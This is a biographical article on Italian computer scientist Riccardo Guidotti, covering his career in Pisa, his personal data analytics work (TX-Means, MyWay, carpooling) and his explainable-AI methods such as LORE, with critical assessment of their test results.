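# Riccardo Guidotti: from personal data analytics to explainable AI

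## Who is Riccardo Guidotti, and where has he studied and worked?

Riccardo Guidotti (born in 1988 in Pitigliano, Tuscany) is an Italian computer scientist and an associate professor at the University of Pisa. He works on explainable AI, which aims to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. He became known from 2018 on for a survey of methods for explaining "black box" models, whose inner workings people cannot see or follow, and for his own methods, above all LORE, which explains individual decisions of such models. Before that he worked on the data that people leave behind when they drive, shop or listen to music. He now leads MIMOSA, a five-year project to build models that need no separate explanation. The bibliographic database entry *Riccardo Guidotti* lists at least 152 papers by him between 2014 and 2025.

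### Studies and posts

Riccardo Guidotti has studied and worked almost entirely in Pisa. He earned his bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Pisa in 2010 and his master's in 2013, both with the highest marks, according to *Guidotti Riccardo*, his page at the KDD Lab, the research group he still belongs to. He stayed in the same department for his doctorate. IBM gave him a fellowship in 2014, and in 2015 he interned at IBM Research in Dublin, the only stay abroad listed in his official biographies.

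His doctoral thesis, *Personal Data Analytics* (Guidotti, 2017), is about programs that find patterns in one person's data and build services on them. It is dated 21 April 2017, and his examination session opened on 29 April. Dino Pedreschi and Fosca Giannotti supervised the work, and Srinivasan Parthasarathy and Ravi Kumar were the referees. In the acknowledgments, Guidotti writes that his supervisors talked him into doing a doctorate and that their enthusiasm taught him to love research.

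By then he was working at ISTI-CNR, the information science institute of Italy's National Research Council (CNR), also in Pisa. In *Personal Analytics and Privacy* (2017), Guidotti and Monreale gave ISTI as his affiliation and the university as hers. He had already won the institute's prize for young staff in 2016, while still a doctoral student. In October 2018, the UnipiNews headline *A un giovane post-doc di Informatica il 'Next Generation Data Scientist Award'* described him as a post-doc. In September 2019, *ISTI Young Researcher Award "Matteo Dellepiane"*, by Barsocchi, Candela and colleagues, still listed him among the institute's staff.

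Guidotti moved to the University of Pisa soon after. The university's *Annual Research Report 2020* (2021) lists him as a member of the computer science department, and the organisers of a seminar in April 2021 introduced him as an assistant professor.

His rank at this stage was RTD-B, which is specific to the Italian system. RTD stands for *ricercatore a tempo determinato*, a researcher on a fixed-term contract, and the B refers to letter b of article 24, paragraph 3, of Law 240 of 2010, under which the University of Pisa created such posts. A type-A contract lasts three years, with a possible extension of two and no guarantee of a job afterwards. A type-B contract also lasts three years, but in the third year the university assesses the holder, and someone who passes and has the national qualification for associate professors moves up to that rank without a new competition. The University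 of Palermo's *2023 Research Activities Plan* fairly translates the title as "Tenure Track Assistant Professor". At the University of Pisa, the post involves between 48 and 96 hours of classroom teaching a year.

The date he became an associate professor is less clear. His KDD Lab page lists him as RTD-B in the running text but as associate professor in the box for his position. His University of Pisa staff profile, *Riccardo Guidotti*, lists him as *professore associato*, which confirms his present rank but not the date. The university's *Annual Research Report 2021* (2022), *Annual Research Report 2022* (2023) and *Annual Research Report 2023* (2024) show that the department promoted two RTD-B computer scientists to associate professor in 2021, two in 2022 and one in 2023, but don't name them. His promotion came between spring 2021 and 2025, when the biography for his talk *From Shapelets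 and Subsequences to Saliency Maps* (2025) gave the new rank. If he became RTD-B in 2020 or 2021, the three-year term would suggest a promotion in 2023 or 2024.

Guidotti joined the editorial board of the journal *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2022. In September 2023 he began leading Pisa's part in a two-year national research project.

### The KDD Lab and the people around him

Guidotti could keep the same colleagues when he changed employers because his research group, the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab), is a joint group of the University of Pisa and ISTI-CNR. According to the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, an Italian foundation that interviewed Giannotti about her work, the lab dates from 1994 and was one of the first research centres for data mining, the search for useful patterns in large collections of data.

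In an early newsletter for the field, Pedreschi (1999), *new web site*, described the lab as a group of the university department and CNUCE, a CNR institute that later merged into ISTI. Its agenda included turning what the algorithms extracted into higher-level, ready-to-use "business rules". This was nearly two decades before explainable AI became an active subject, and many of Guidotti's explanations also take the form of rules. He trained in a place where people already expected to be able to read the result of an analysis, though it would be too much to call the 1999 programme an ancestor of LORE.

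The lab has mainly studied human mobility, social networks, shopping records and privacy, and later added fairness and explainable AI. Mirco Nanni now heads it, according to ISTI-CNR's *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (KDD)*. The lab has a third base at the Scuola Normale Superiore, a small and very selective university in Pisa, according to the University of Pisa's *Salvatore Ruggieri*.

Fosca Giannotti is now full professor of artificial intelligence at the Scuola Normale and a research associate at ISTI-CNR, according to her author profile, Social Europe's *Fosca Giannotti*. She was a pioneer in mining mobility data, the traces of people's movements, and her interests have since shifted towards trustworthy and explainable AI, on which she leads a large European grant. She was first a thesis supervisor to Guidotti and then a regular co-author.

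Dino Pedreschi, the other supervisor, is full professor of computer science at the University of Pisa and has led the lab jointly with Giannotti. The KDD Lab's *Pedreschi Dino* lists his research areas as mobility, social networks and privacy-preserving data mining, which means analysing data without exposing the people in it. Since 2023 he has headed the Pisa group, which includes Guidotti, in the "human-centered AI" branch of FAIR, a national research partnership.

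Anna Monreale, a professor in the same department, works on privacy. She tutored Pellungrini (2020) for *Modeling & Predicting Privacy Risk in Personal Data*, a doctoral thesis on the risk that personal records pose to the people they describe, and has been on the board of the journal *Transactions on Data Privacy* since 2013. She is very probably the "Anna" whom Guidotti thanks for helping to correct his thesis. In 2020 she and Guidotti organised XKDD, a workshop on explainable data mining.

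Salvatore Ruggieri is a full professor at Pisa and a senior member of the lab. He works on explainable AI and algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions disadvantage some groups. He was programme co-chair of the 2020 FAT*, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and Guidotti served on that year's programme committee.

Franco Turini came to data mining from the design and theory of programming languages. He and Ruggieri led Pisa's part in NoBIAS, a European project on bias in AI. The department's reports list both men under the project for 2020 and 2021, but only Ruggieri from 2022, so Turini's present post is uncertain. His importance for Guidotti is clearer. An earlier University of Pisa biography, also titled *Riccardo Guidotti*, includes a short list of publications, and Guidotti, Monreale, Ruggieri, Turini, Giannotti and Pedreschi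 wrote both the 2018 survey and the 2019 article on LORE.

### Awards

ISTI gave Guidotti its Young Researcher Award four years in a row, from 2016 to 2019. The institute's laboratories fund this internal prize for staff under 35, which mostly measures how much a young researcher publishes in well-ranked places. According to Barsocchi and colleagues, the committee for the 2019 edition scored every paper that a candidate had published in the previous year, with 10 points for an article in a top-class journal, 8 for a paper at a leading conference, and 1 for a paper at a minor workshop. Guidotti was one of three winners among nine applicants in the "Beginner" category, for those under 32, and received €1,000 for his research.

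The IEEE International Conference on Data Science and Advanced Analytics gave Guidotti its Next Generation Data Scientist Award in Turin on 3 October 2018. The award is meant to encourage young people to do both foundational research and applied work in data science, according to the KDD Lab's *Next Generation Data Scientist Award to Riccardo Guidotti*.

In 2021 Guidotti shared the Marco Somalvico Award with Elena Bellodi. The Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA) gives this €1,500 prize every two years. AIxIA (2021) sought a young researcher who had worked in Italy and made a significant personal contribution to AI. The current rules, in AIxIA's *"Marco Somalvico" Artificial Intelligence Award*, require candidates to be under 37 and to have spent at least three of the previous five years at Italian institutions. Earlier winners include Marco Dorigo (1996), who invented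 the search method known as ant colony optimisation, and Roberto Navigli (2013), who works on how computers can distinguish the meanings of words.

### The terms his work uses, in one loan application

Data mining is the search for patterns in records, such as a bank's records of 10,000 past loans, which list each borrower's age, income and debts and whether the borrower repaid. One way to search is *clustering*, in which an algorithm sorts the borrowers into groups of similar people without being told what the groups should be. It might separate young people with small loans from older people with large debts. The bank must then decide whether the groups mean anything.

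A *classifier* does have right answers to learn from. The bank gives it old records with their outcomes, and it learns to give a new applicant one of a few fixed labels, here "grant" or "refuse". The University of Pisa (2017) used credit scores in its course material as one example of what such models predict from personal data.

The easiest classifier to read is a *decision tree*, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The bank's tree might have only two questions. The first is whether the applicant earns at least €25,000 a year. If not, the bank refuses the loan. If so, the second question is whether the applicant owes more than €10,000. The bank refuses those who do and grants the loan to those who don't. If a woman earns €30,000 and owes €12,000, anyone at the bank can tell her that she was refused because of her debt, and that she would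 have got the loan if she had owed €2,000 less.

If the bank replaces the tree with a neural network, the network multiplies and adds the applicant's figures using many thousands of numerical settings and outputs "refuse". Each step is simple arithmetic, but no one can tell from the settings why the result was "refuse", so the network is a *black box*. A decision tree can also be a black box to the applicant if the bank keeps it secret.

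Giannotti used much the same example in her interview with the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti. She argued that people who apply for a mortgage or an insurance policy should learn why they were accepted or, if they were rejected, what they could do to qualify. There are two ways to give the woman in the example this information.

The bank can keep the network and add a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate program produces after the network has made its decision. The program might make several hundred altered copies of her application, some with a little more income and some with a little less debt, and run each through the network. If the decision tends to change when the debt drops below €11,500, the program reports that she was over that limit. This is useful to her, but the program infers the limit only from the network's decisions and can be wrong. The network may have refused some copies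 with debts of €11,000 and accepted others with €13,000, in which case the limit is only approximate.

The bank can instead go back to a model that is *interpretable by design*, such as the two-question tree, whose decision logic a person can read. The reason she hears is then the exact rule that decided her case, with no second program that might misdescribe it. But the tree may be less accurate. Using only two questions about income and debt, the bank may turn away people who would have repaid, and a network that picks up subtler patterns might have recognized some of them. A tree with 500 questions might too, but hardly anyone could follow it.

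## What did he work on before explainable AI?

Before explainable AI, Guidotti worked on personal data analytics, the subject of his 2017 thesis. He had already outlined the idea with Trasarti and colleagues in *Towards user-centric data management* (2015).

### The argument of the thesis

Phones record where people go, loyalty cards what they buy, and streaming services what they listen to. Guidotti cites an estimate of more than 5 gigabytes of such data per person per year, not counting photos and videos. The data are valuable because people have regular habits. Most, for instance, commute between the same two places every working day. But companies hold the records and use them mainly for marketing, and each company sees only the data from its own service. People have no tools for learning from their own data.

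A *personal data store*, where someone keeps her own records and decides who may use them, solves half of this problem. Other researchers had already designed such stores, and the World Economic Forum had promoted them. Guidotti argued that a store full of GPS readings is of little use to an owner who can't analyse them. Most existing algorithms required either an expert to run them or data that the owner didn't have.

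He proposed to start with *parameter-free* algorithms, which adjust to each person's data without an expert choosing the settings. Their results go into a personal data model, a compact profile of habits such as typical shopping baskets, usual routes or how repetitively someone listens to one genre. A service that uses the model to predict where someone is driving needs only that person's habits, but one that looks for commuters who could share a car needs many people's. For services that need many people's habits, Guidotti wanted to link the data stores in a peer-to-peer network with no central node. Users would share some of their patterns, but not the raw records, and get better services in return.

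He tested the algorithms and services on data about car movements, supermarket purchases, music listening and Twitter posts. Besides the work described below, the thesis includes a measure of how unpredictable a customer's shopping is, a route planner that learns from experienced drivers, and an estimate of well-being from supermarket purchases. One chapter describes LivLab, a version of the data store with a home page where users could see statistics on their own movements and purchases. But the main experiments used car and supermarket data that companies had collected centrally, so they provide little evidence about whether the peer network would work.

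### TX-Means: sorting one person's shopping

TX-Means is the clearest example of a parameter-free algorithm in the thesis. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues presented it in *Clustering Individual Transactional Data for Masses of Users* at KDD 2017, a leading data mining conference. The algorithm works on transactional data, in which each record is a set of items, such as a shopping basket. It groups one customer's similar baskets together and gives each group a *representative basket* that shows what its baskets typically contain.

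Each customer needs a separate clustering because customers differ in how many habits they have. One may make two kinds of shopping trip and another ten. Most clustering algorithms require someone to choose the number of groups, or some other setting, in advance. An analyst can do that for one dataset but not for a million customers.

To compare two baskets, TX-Means uses the *Jaccard distance*:

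d(a, b) = 1 − (number of items in both baskets) / (number of items in at least one)

Identical baskets have distance 0, and baskets with nothing in common have distance 1. The measure ignores products that are in neither basket, which matters because a shop sells thousands of products and a basket holds only a few.

Suppose a customer has five baskets, all containing bread. TX-Means starts with all five in one group and sets the bread aside, since an item in every basket doesn't help distinguish them. It then draws several pairs of baskets at random and keeps the least similar pair, say baskets 1 and 4, as starting points.

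| Basket | Contents without bread | Distance to basket 1 | Distance to basket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | milk, eggs | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | milk, eggs, flour | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | milk | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | wine, cheese | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | wine, cheese | 1 | 0 |

TX-Means assigns each basket to the nearer starting point, which puts baskets 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in the other. To build a representative for each group, it starts with the items that all the group's baskets share, then adds the other items, most frequent first, as long as this lowers the sum of the squared distances between the representative and the baskets. In the first group, milk alone gives a sum of 0.69. Adding eggs lowers it to 0.36, but adding flour as well raises it to 0.56, so the representative is milk and eggs. The second group's representative is wine and cheese. TX-Means then reassigns the baskets to the nearer representative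 and repeats these steps until the total sum stops falling. Here no basket changes group, so the split is finished.

TX-Means then checks whether two groups are better than one. A single representative for all five baskets would contain milk, eggs, wine and cheese, a shopping trip that this customer never made. The sum of squared distances would also be 1.67 instead of 0.36. But splitting almost always reduces distances, so a rule based only on distance would put every basket in its own group. TX-Means therefore uses the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and subtracts a penalty for extra groups. If two groups score higher than one, TX-Means keeps the split, puts the bread back and tries to split each half again. If not, the group is final.

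Five baskets are enough to show the steps but too few for a reliable BIC, which works best when there are many more baskets than different items. Even the real supermarket customers, with about 240 baskets and 100 different items each, met this condition only loosely.

Guidotti and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial data, where they knew the true groups. They generated either 100,000 datasets (according to the paper's text) or 10,000 (according to a caption), each with 1,000 to 10,000 baskets and 4 to 16 true groups. They scored the results by *normalized mutual information*, which is 1 when the groups found match the true ones and about 0 when they are unrelated. TX-Means had a median score of 0.97, took a few seconds per dataset and missed the true number of groups by about two on average.

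Two competing algorithms came within 0.03 of that score, but both took around a hundred times as long as TX-Means. Practical, which is also parameter-free, missed the number of groups by about 50. TK-Means, which Giannotti had worked on in 2002 and from which TX-Means takes its way of building representatives, got the number right when the researchers tuned it for each dataset. The main gain from TX-Means was therefore speed without tuning, and the gain in the purity of the groups was much smaller.

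TX-Means did worse than other methods on some simpler tests. On three artificial designs it scored between 0.66 and 0.87, while an older algorithm called CLOPE, given its best setting in advance, scored at least 0.99 and was faster. On real data with known classes, TX-Means ranked first of six methods for zoo animals, a close second for mushrooms, and fifth for the votes of members of the US Congress. TX-Means is therefore useful when there are thousands of datasets and no analyst to tune a method for each, but an analyst with one dataset and time to tune may do better with another method.

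An Italian supermarket chain supplied data on 2.67 million shopping sessions by about 10,000 loyal customers in the province of Livorno between 2010 and 2013. TX-Means found between 2 and 22 groups of baskets per customer, about five on average. One customer had a group typified by bread, pasta, yogurt, breakfast snacks and tomato sauce, and another group that mixed fresh food with shampoo and toothpaste.

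The researchers used these groups to build a *personal cart assistant*, which suggests what else to put on a shopping list. It finds the group whose representative is closest to the unfinished list, then suggests items from the past baskets in that group that are most similar to the list. The researchers trained it on the first three years and tested it on the fourth by hiding part of each basket. It beat all four alternatives, including one that suggested the customer's most frequent purchases. It beat the second best by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the accuracy of the suggestions more than their completeness. The researchers estimated that this meant one to three more correct items. The gain is modest, and the test can't show whether shoppers would want the suggestions, since it only compares them with what people bought anyway.

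### MyWay: predicting where a driver will be

TX-Means needs only one person's data. *MyWay* (Trasarti, Guidotti and colleagues, 2014) predicted where a driver would be some minutes later from the part of the trip already driven, and tested what people gain by pooling their patterns.

MyWay first groups a driver's past trips by how close they are in space and time. It drops the rare trips and keeps the most central trip of each remaining group as a *routine*. Together, the routines form the driver's mobility profile. During a new trip, MyWay looks for the routine that best fits the journey so far, excluding any that strays too far from the most recent stretch of the journey. It then follows that routine forward to predict where the driver will be in, say, ten minutes.

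The researchers compared three strategies. The individual strategy uses only the driver's own routines, and the collective strategy uses everybody's. The hierarchical strategy starts with the driver's own routines and uses everybody's only if none of the driver's own fits.

The data came from GPS devices that Octo Telematics installed in cars for insurance. The data covered 9.8 million trips by about 159,000 vehicles in and around Tuscany in May 2011. From these, the researchers selected about 5,000 drivers who made at least 20 weekday trips through the province of Pisa. They used three weeks to build the profiles and the fourth to test them, cutting each test trip after a third or two thirds of its length. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within a set distance of the real position. This distance ranged from 50 metres to 1 kilometre, and they usually allowed 30 seconds of leeway.

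About 27% of the drivers had no routine, so the individual strategy could not predict their trips. With the collective strategy, the share of trips for which MyWay could make a prediction rose by 30–45%, to more than 85%, but accuracy fell by 15–20%, because other people's habits predict a driver's trips less well than the driver's own. The hierarchical strategy kept the wide coverage and regained about 10% in accuracy. It was the best of the three, which supports the thesis's claim that sharing patterns improves a service.

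The researchers also built a predictor from everyone's raw trips. It was less than 3% more accurate than the collective strategy, which cut the data sent by more than 97% by sharing profiles instead of trips. For this task, drivers would lose little accuracy by keeping their full records to themselves.

The proportion of all test trips that MyWay predicted correctly rose as more drivers shared their profiles, but stayed below 30%. Much of the difficulty was timing. When the researchers ignored timing and allowed an error of 500 metres, even the individual strategy made a prediction for 87% of trips and got more than 70% of those right. MyWay also relies on a central coordinator to store the shared profiles, so it is less decentralised than the network Guidotti had in mind.

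### Carpooling: how many cars could stay at home?

In the abstract of his thesis, Guidotti gives fewer cars on the road as an example of what everybody could gain from sharing. The evidence comes mainly from *Never drive alone* (Guidotti, Nanni and colleagues, 2016), which used the same Tuscan GPS data. The paper looked at regular trips, such as commuting, because sharing these saves more than sharing the occasional long journeys that most ride-sharing sites arrange.

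The researchers counted a trip as a routine if someone made it at least eight times on the month's working days. One driver could take another as a passenger if the driver's usual route passed near the passenger's start and destination at about the right times. The passenger could walk a total of at most 1 kilometre and shift her schedule by a total of at most 30 minutes, while the driver changed nothing. The researchers drew a network with an arrow from each passenger to every driver who could take her.

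Finding the best set of matches in such a network takes too long, because many people could be either driver or passenger and each choice rules out others. The researchers therefore used a shortcut, matching the passengers with the fewest options first and giving them the drivers whom the fewest others could use. To break ties, they adapted a method for ranking web pages, which rated passengers higher if they could get lifts from many highly rated drivers, and drivers higher if they could offer lifts to many highly rated passengers. Each car could take four passengers, and anyone who left their car at home in the morning also needed a lift back.

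| | Pisa | Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Routines | 7,383 | 9,801 |
| Routines that someone else could serve | 1,717 | 3,305 |
| Routines matched with a driver | 1,331 | 2,546 |
| Share of possible passenger routines matched | 78% | 77% |
| Share of all routines matched | 18% | 26% |

Guidotti and colleagues write in their summary that about 77% of the trips could be saved, but this counts only trips that had a possible driver. The reduction in regular car trips is 18% in Pisa and 26% in Florence. Among people in Pisa with at least one possible match, fewer than 5% still drove alone in the best arrangement, compared with about 12% with random matching.

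A cut of a fifth or a quarter would still save a lot of driving, which the researchers estimated at about 10,900 kilometres a day in Pisa and 16,700 in Florence. Their sample covered only about a tenth of the cars in circulation, and more people might find a match in a larger one. But the result depends heavily on how far people will walk. In a trial on 1,000 profiles, about 60% of users had a match if they would walk 3 kilometres, but only 10% if they would walk 500 metres.

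The simulation also assumes that everyone accepts the lift on offer, and reluctance to ride with strangers is one reason carpooling schemes stay small. In *The GRAAL of carpooling*, Guidotti (2017) and his co-authors addressed this by also considering how much people would enjoy each other's company. They used an online survey to decide how much weight to give this, and tested the method on data from Rome and San Francisco. The method still needed far fewer cars, but again only in a computation, and none of this work shows that any commuters actually left their cars at home.

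### What shared patterns give away

All the collective services depend on people revealing their habits, and habits can identify a person. A commuter's two main routines show roughly where she lives, where she works and when her home is empty. MyWay leaves out unusual trips, which may well include some of the most sensitive ones, but it keeps the daily route, which could best identify the profile's owner. Trasarti and colleagues argued correctly that a profile reveals less than the full record, but they did not test how easily someone could trace a profile back to its owner. In the thesis, Guidotti called the trade-off acceptable and left the privacy analysis for later.

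He returned to it in the same year with Monreale, the group's privacy specialist. Guidotti and Monreale concede that removing names is often not enough, since others had already re-identified people in supposedly anonymous health records, GPS tracks and film ratings. They propose that people decide what to share, with whom and at what level of privacy. To prevent privacy attacks, software would also transform the data before they leave the owner's store, an approach known as *privacy by design*. This is better than trusting a company to protect the data after it has collected them.

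But the paper is a short position statement that doesn't propose or test a particular transformation. It doesn't settle how much protection a shared routine needs, or whether the routine would still be useful once transformed. For example, a carpooling service that allows 1 kilometre of walking can't blur people's addresses by several kilometres. Letting users choose what to share is also weak protection if they can't judge the risk, and once they have shared a pattern, the recipient may keep it or combine it with other data. The store also gives people control over only a copy of their data, while the phone company, the insurer and the supermarket still have their own copies.

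## How did he come to explain black-box models?

In his summary of MIMOSA, in the University of Pisa's *Abstract dei progetti FIS*, Guidotti dates his background in explainable AI from 2018. He probably started a little earlier, since his group's long survey of the field first came out in February 2018, ten months after the date on his thesis.

The papers from that year give the group's reasons rather than his own. One was discrimination. A 2008 paper by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini on discrimination-aware data mining had led to a line of research on finding and avoiding unfair decisions. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues argued in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) that some ideas from this research could help with the broader problem of explaining opaque algorithms. A model that learns from biased decisions can repeat the bias without anyone noticing.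 The group's standard example was COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, the score had rated black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white ones.

The other reason was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that legal scholars disagree about how much this requires. It also quotes the law as requiring "meaningful explanations", which is stronger than the GDPR's wording. But it correctly says that any such right would remain a "dead letter" if nobody could explain the models.

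### The 2018 survey

The survey's main contribution was to sort a scattered literature by the problem each method tries to solve. It distinguishes four problems, which the bank from the earlier loan example could face:

| Problem | In the bank example |
|---|---|
| Model explanation | Find a small tree that imitates the whole network |
| Outcome explanation | Find out why the network refused one woman |
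| Model inspection | See how the network's output changes as debt rises |
| Transparent box design | Train a readable tree on the loan records and use it instead of the network |

Within each problem, Guidotti and his co-authors grouped the methods by the kind of explanation, the kind of black box and the kind of data. They also distinguished accuracy from fidelity. *Accuracy* is how often a model gives the right answer, while *fidelity* is how often a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a black box, gives the same answer as the black box. A surrogate that closely copies an inaccurate model therefore has high fidelity but low accuracy.

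The survey also found that few researchers had considered how much their users knew, or had measured how long people took to understand an explanation. Most counted rules or measured the depth of a tree. Guidotti and colleagues warned that even trees and rules are readable only at a reasonable size. The group published a second survey, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, in 2021.

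### How LORE explains a decision

LORE, short for Local Rule-based Explanations, is the group's method for outcome explanation. It works on data in tables and doesn't need access to the black box's internals, but it does need to run an unlimited number of test cases through it. This is realistic for a court or a company testing its own product, as Guidotti and colleagues point out, but hardly for a rejected applicant acting alone.

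The method assumes that a black box may follow a very complicated logic overall but a simple one among cases similar to the one being explained. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had already used this idea in two well-known methods. *LIME* makes random variations of a case and reports how much each feature, such as age or income, counted for or against the decision. *Anchor* looks for a rule that is almost always enough to produce the decision.

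Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues presented the published version of LORE in *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making* (2019). In their example, a black box denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car.

LORE first creates two sets of artificial neighbours, people similar to the applicant. The black box denies a loan to everyone in one set and grants it to everyone in the other, as far as LORE can find such people. To create them, it uses a *genetic algorithm*, which imitates evolution. Each set starts as identical copies of the applicant. LORE then lets some pairs swap values, so that a 25-year-old clerk earning 800 and a 30-year-old employer earning 2,000 might exchange jobs and incomes. It also changes some values at random, drawing the new ones from those that are common in the data. After each round it keeps the candidates with the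 highest *fitness*, and it stops after ten rounds. For the set with the same decision, the fitness of a candidate z for applicant x is:

fitness(z) = S + (1 − d(x, z)) − C

S is 1 if the black box makes the same decision for x and z and 0 otherwise, d is the distance between them from 0 to 1, and C is 1 if z is an exact copy of x and 0 otherwise. A candidate at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 with the same decision and 0.9 with the opposite one. An exact copy scores 1, so the algorithm favours people who are close to the applicant but not identical. For the other set, S is 1 when the two decisions differ.

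LORE then trains a decision tree on both sets. Half of the neighbours should fall on each side of the decision, so the tree has plenty of examples of both "deny" and "grant". The applicant's path through the tree gives the rule: the black box denied the loan because the applicant is 25 or younger, is a clerk and earns 900 or less.

LORE finds what would change the decision by counting, for each branch that ends in "grant", the conditions the applicant fails.

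| Branch ending in "grant" | Conditions failed |
|---|---|
| 25 or younger, clerk, income above 900 | 1 (income) |
| Over 17 and up to 25, employer | 1 (job) |
| Over 25, income up to 1,500, owns a car | 2 (age, car) |
| Over 25, income above 1,500 | 2 (age, income) |

LORE keeps the branches with the fewest failed conditions and reports them as *counterfactual rules*. This applicant would get the loan if they earned more than 900 or were an employer. Counting conditions is a crude measure of effort, since a small pay rise and becoming an employer each count as one change.

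### How well it did against LIME and Anchor

The researchers tested LORE on three public datasets: *adult*, which has census-type data on 48,842 people and their income class; *compas*, with more than 10,000 defendants; and *german*, with 1,000 borrowers. They trained a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees), a neural network and a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary that can be highly curved, as black boxes on each dataset. The table shows each explainer's *hit* score, the researchers' term for how often its surrogate agreed with the black box on the case it was explaining.

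| Black box | german: LORE / LIME | compas: LORE / LIME | adult: LORE / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 / 0.880 | 0.941 / 0.826 | 0.901 / 0.824 |
| Neural network | 0.980 / 1.000 | 0.987 / 0.902 | 0.918 / 0.998 |
| Support vector machine | 1.000 / 0.966 | 0.997 / 0.900 | 0.985 / 0.987 |

LORE was clearly better in six of the nine comparisons and clearly worse in one, the neural network on *adult*. The 2018 and 2019 papers report identical scores but describe different training-test splits and a different setting for the genetic algorithm, so at least one description is probably wrong.

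Across all datasets and black boxes, LORE's fidelity averaged 0.993 out of 1, higher and less variable than LIME's. But the researchers measured fidelity on the same artificial neighbours they had used to train the tree, which makes a high score easy to reach. The hit score is a better test, and the genetic algorithm made little difference to it. LORE scored 0.962, while a simpler method that added random neighbours and balanced the two decisions scored 0.968.

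Anchor's rules were more precise than LORE's, because Anchor keeps adding conditions until it estimates a precision of at least 95%. LORE's rules covered more people and varied less. When the researchers explained each case ten times, the sets of features in LORE's rules had an average overlap of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the dataset and black box, compared with 0.32 to 0.79 for Anchor. LORE's overlap was higher in all nine comparisons, but in three of them by only 0.01 or 0.02. An overlap of 0.75 means, for example, that two explanations share three features out of four, so someone who asked twice about the same case could still get different reasons.

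The counterfactual rules were less reliable than the rules for the original decision. In the 2018 tests, the researchers changed each case as a counterfactual rule suggested and submitted it to the black box again. The black box gave the predicted new decision only 59% of the time. In 2019 Guidotti and colleagues reported that LORE's suggestions worked 78% of the time on *german* and 87% on *compas*. Their version of a competing method, which looks for the single closest case with a different decision, reached 31% and 80% and required many more changes. One likely cause of LORE's failures is that it changes each case only just enough to cross the tree's threshold, so a small error in the threshold can make the suggestion fail.

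The researchers also claimed that LORE's explanations are easier to understand than LIME's. That is plausible, since "income above 900" is easier to act on than a weight of 0.11, but they did not test it on people and listed such experiments as future work.

### Unrealistic neighbours and unstable answers

LORE changes features without checking that they still fit together. The artificial neighbours it generates could include a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the black box's outputs for such impossible people would then shape the explanation of a real decision. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which presents a rival method, objects that LORE's artificial data distort the original distribution. It adds that LORE's rules are too complicated and inconsistent with the results of SHAP, an explainer based on game theory. The objection about distortion is serious, but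 the inconsistency with SHAP is weaker evidence because SHAP can be wrong too.

The group has addressed some of these problems. A later version of LORE creates several sets of neighbours, trains a tree on each and merges the trees into one, since averages vary less than single results. Users can also specify which features can't change. With the original LORE, a defendant might learn that a lower risk score required being white, which the defendant couldn't act on, though a judge could use it to spot bias.

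In 2020 Guidotti and Monreale published *Data-Agnostic Local Neighborhood Generation*, on creating neighbours for any type of data. This lets such explainers handle more cases, but it doesn't by itself make the neighbours realistic. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (2020) describes a variant of LORE for images. The variant works on a compressed representation of each picture and generates example images that get the same decision and others that get a different one. This makes more sense than changing pixels one by one, which would mostly produce noise.

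The tests also had a deeper problem. Suppose a network refuses people because of their debts, and nearly everyone with large debts also has a low income. A surrogate that looks only at income would agree with the network almost every time, so it would have high fidelity but give the wrong reason.

In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2020) created artificial classifiers with readable logic, so that he knew the true reason for every decision. He could then score explainers on whether they found that reason, not just on fidelity, which is how well they predict the classifier's decisions. Guidotti concluded that this makes explanations easy to check and shows how good different explainers are. It is a better test than fidelity, but an explainer that succeeds on an artificial classifier may still fail on a large neural network, whose true reasons nobody knows.

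### From single decisions to the whole model

LORE explains one decision, but a regulator or a bank may want to understand the whole model. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), Pedreschi, Giannotti, Guidotti and four colleagues proposed building a global explanation from many local ones.

The plan starts by explaining every case in a dataset separately, which produces many rules. An algorithm then merges the two most similar rules into a more general one and repeats this until only one rule is left. It then goes back to the stage that best balances fidelity with a small number of rules.

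In a first test, the researchers explained a random forest trained on *compas*. Merging LORE's rules reduced them from about 600 to about 50, with comparable fidelity. The result was encouraging, but the researchers called for far more testing, and 50 rules are still a lot for a person to take in.

The plan also depends on similar cases having similar explanations. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that a model without this property must have learned the quirks of its training data and would do badly on new cases. But the group's survey describes neural networks that classify images very well and still classify an image differently after a change too small for people to see. The assumption may be safer for tables of loan applicants than for images. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues developed the local-to-global idea further in *GLocalX* (2021).

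### What carried over from personal data analytics

The KDD Lab profile lists explainable models among Guidotti's topics, alongside personal analytics, clustering and transactional data. One link between explainable models and personal analytics is explicit in the LORE paper. Guidotti and colleagues criticise LIME because the user must choose how many features to include, and Anchor because the user must set a level of precision. They call LORE parameter-free, a quality Guidotti had also wanted in personal data analytics. LORE does have several settings, such as the number of neighbours and rounds, but the researchers fixed them in advance so that users don't have to.

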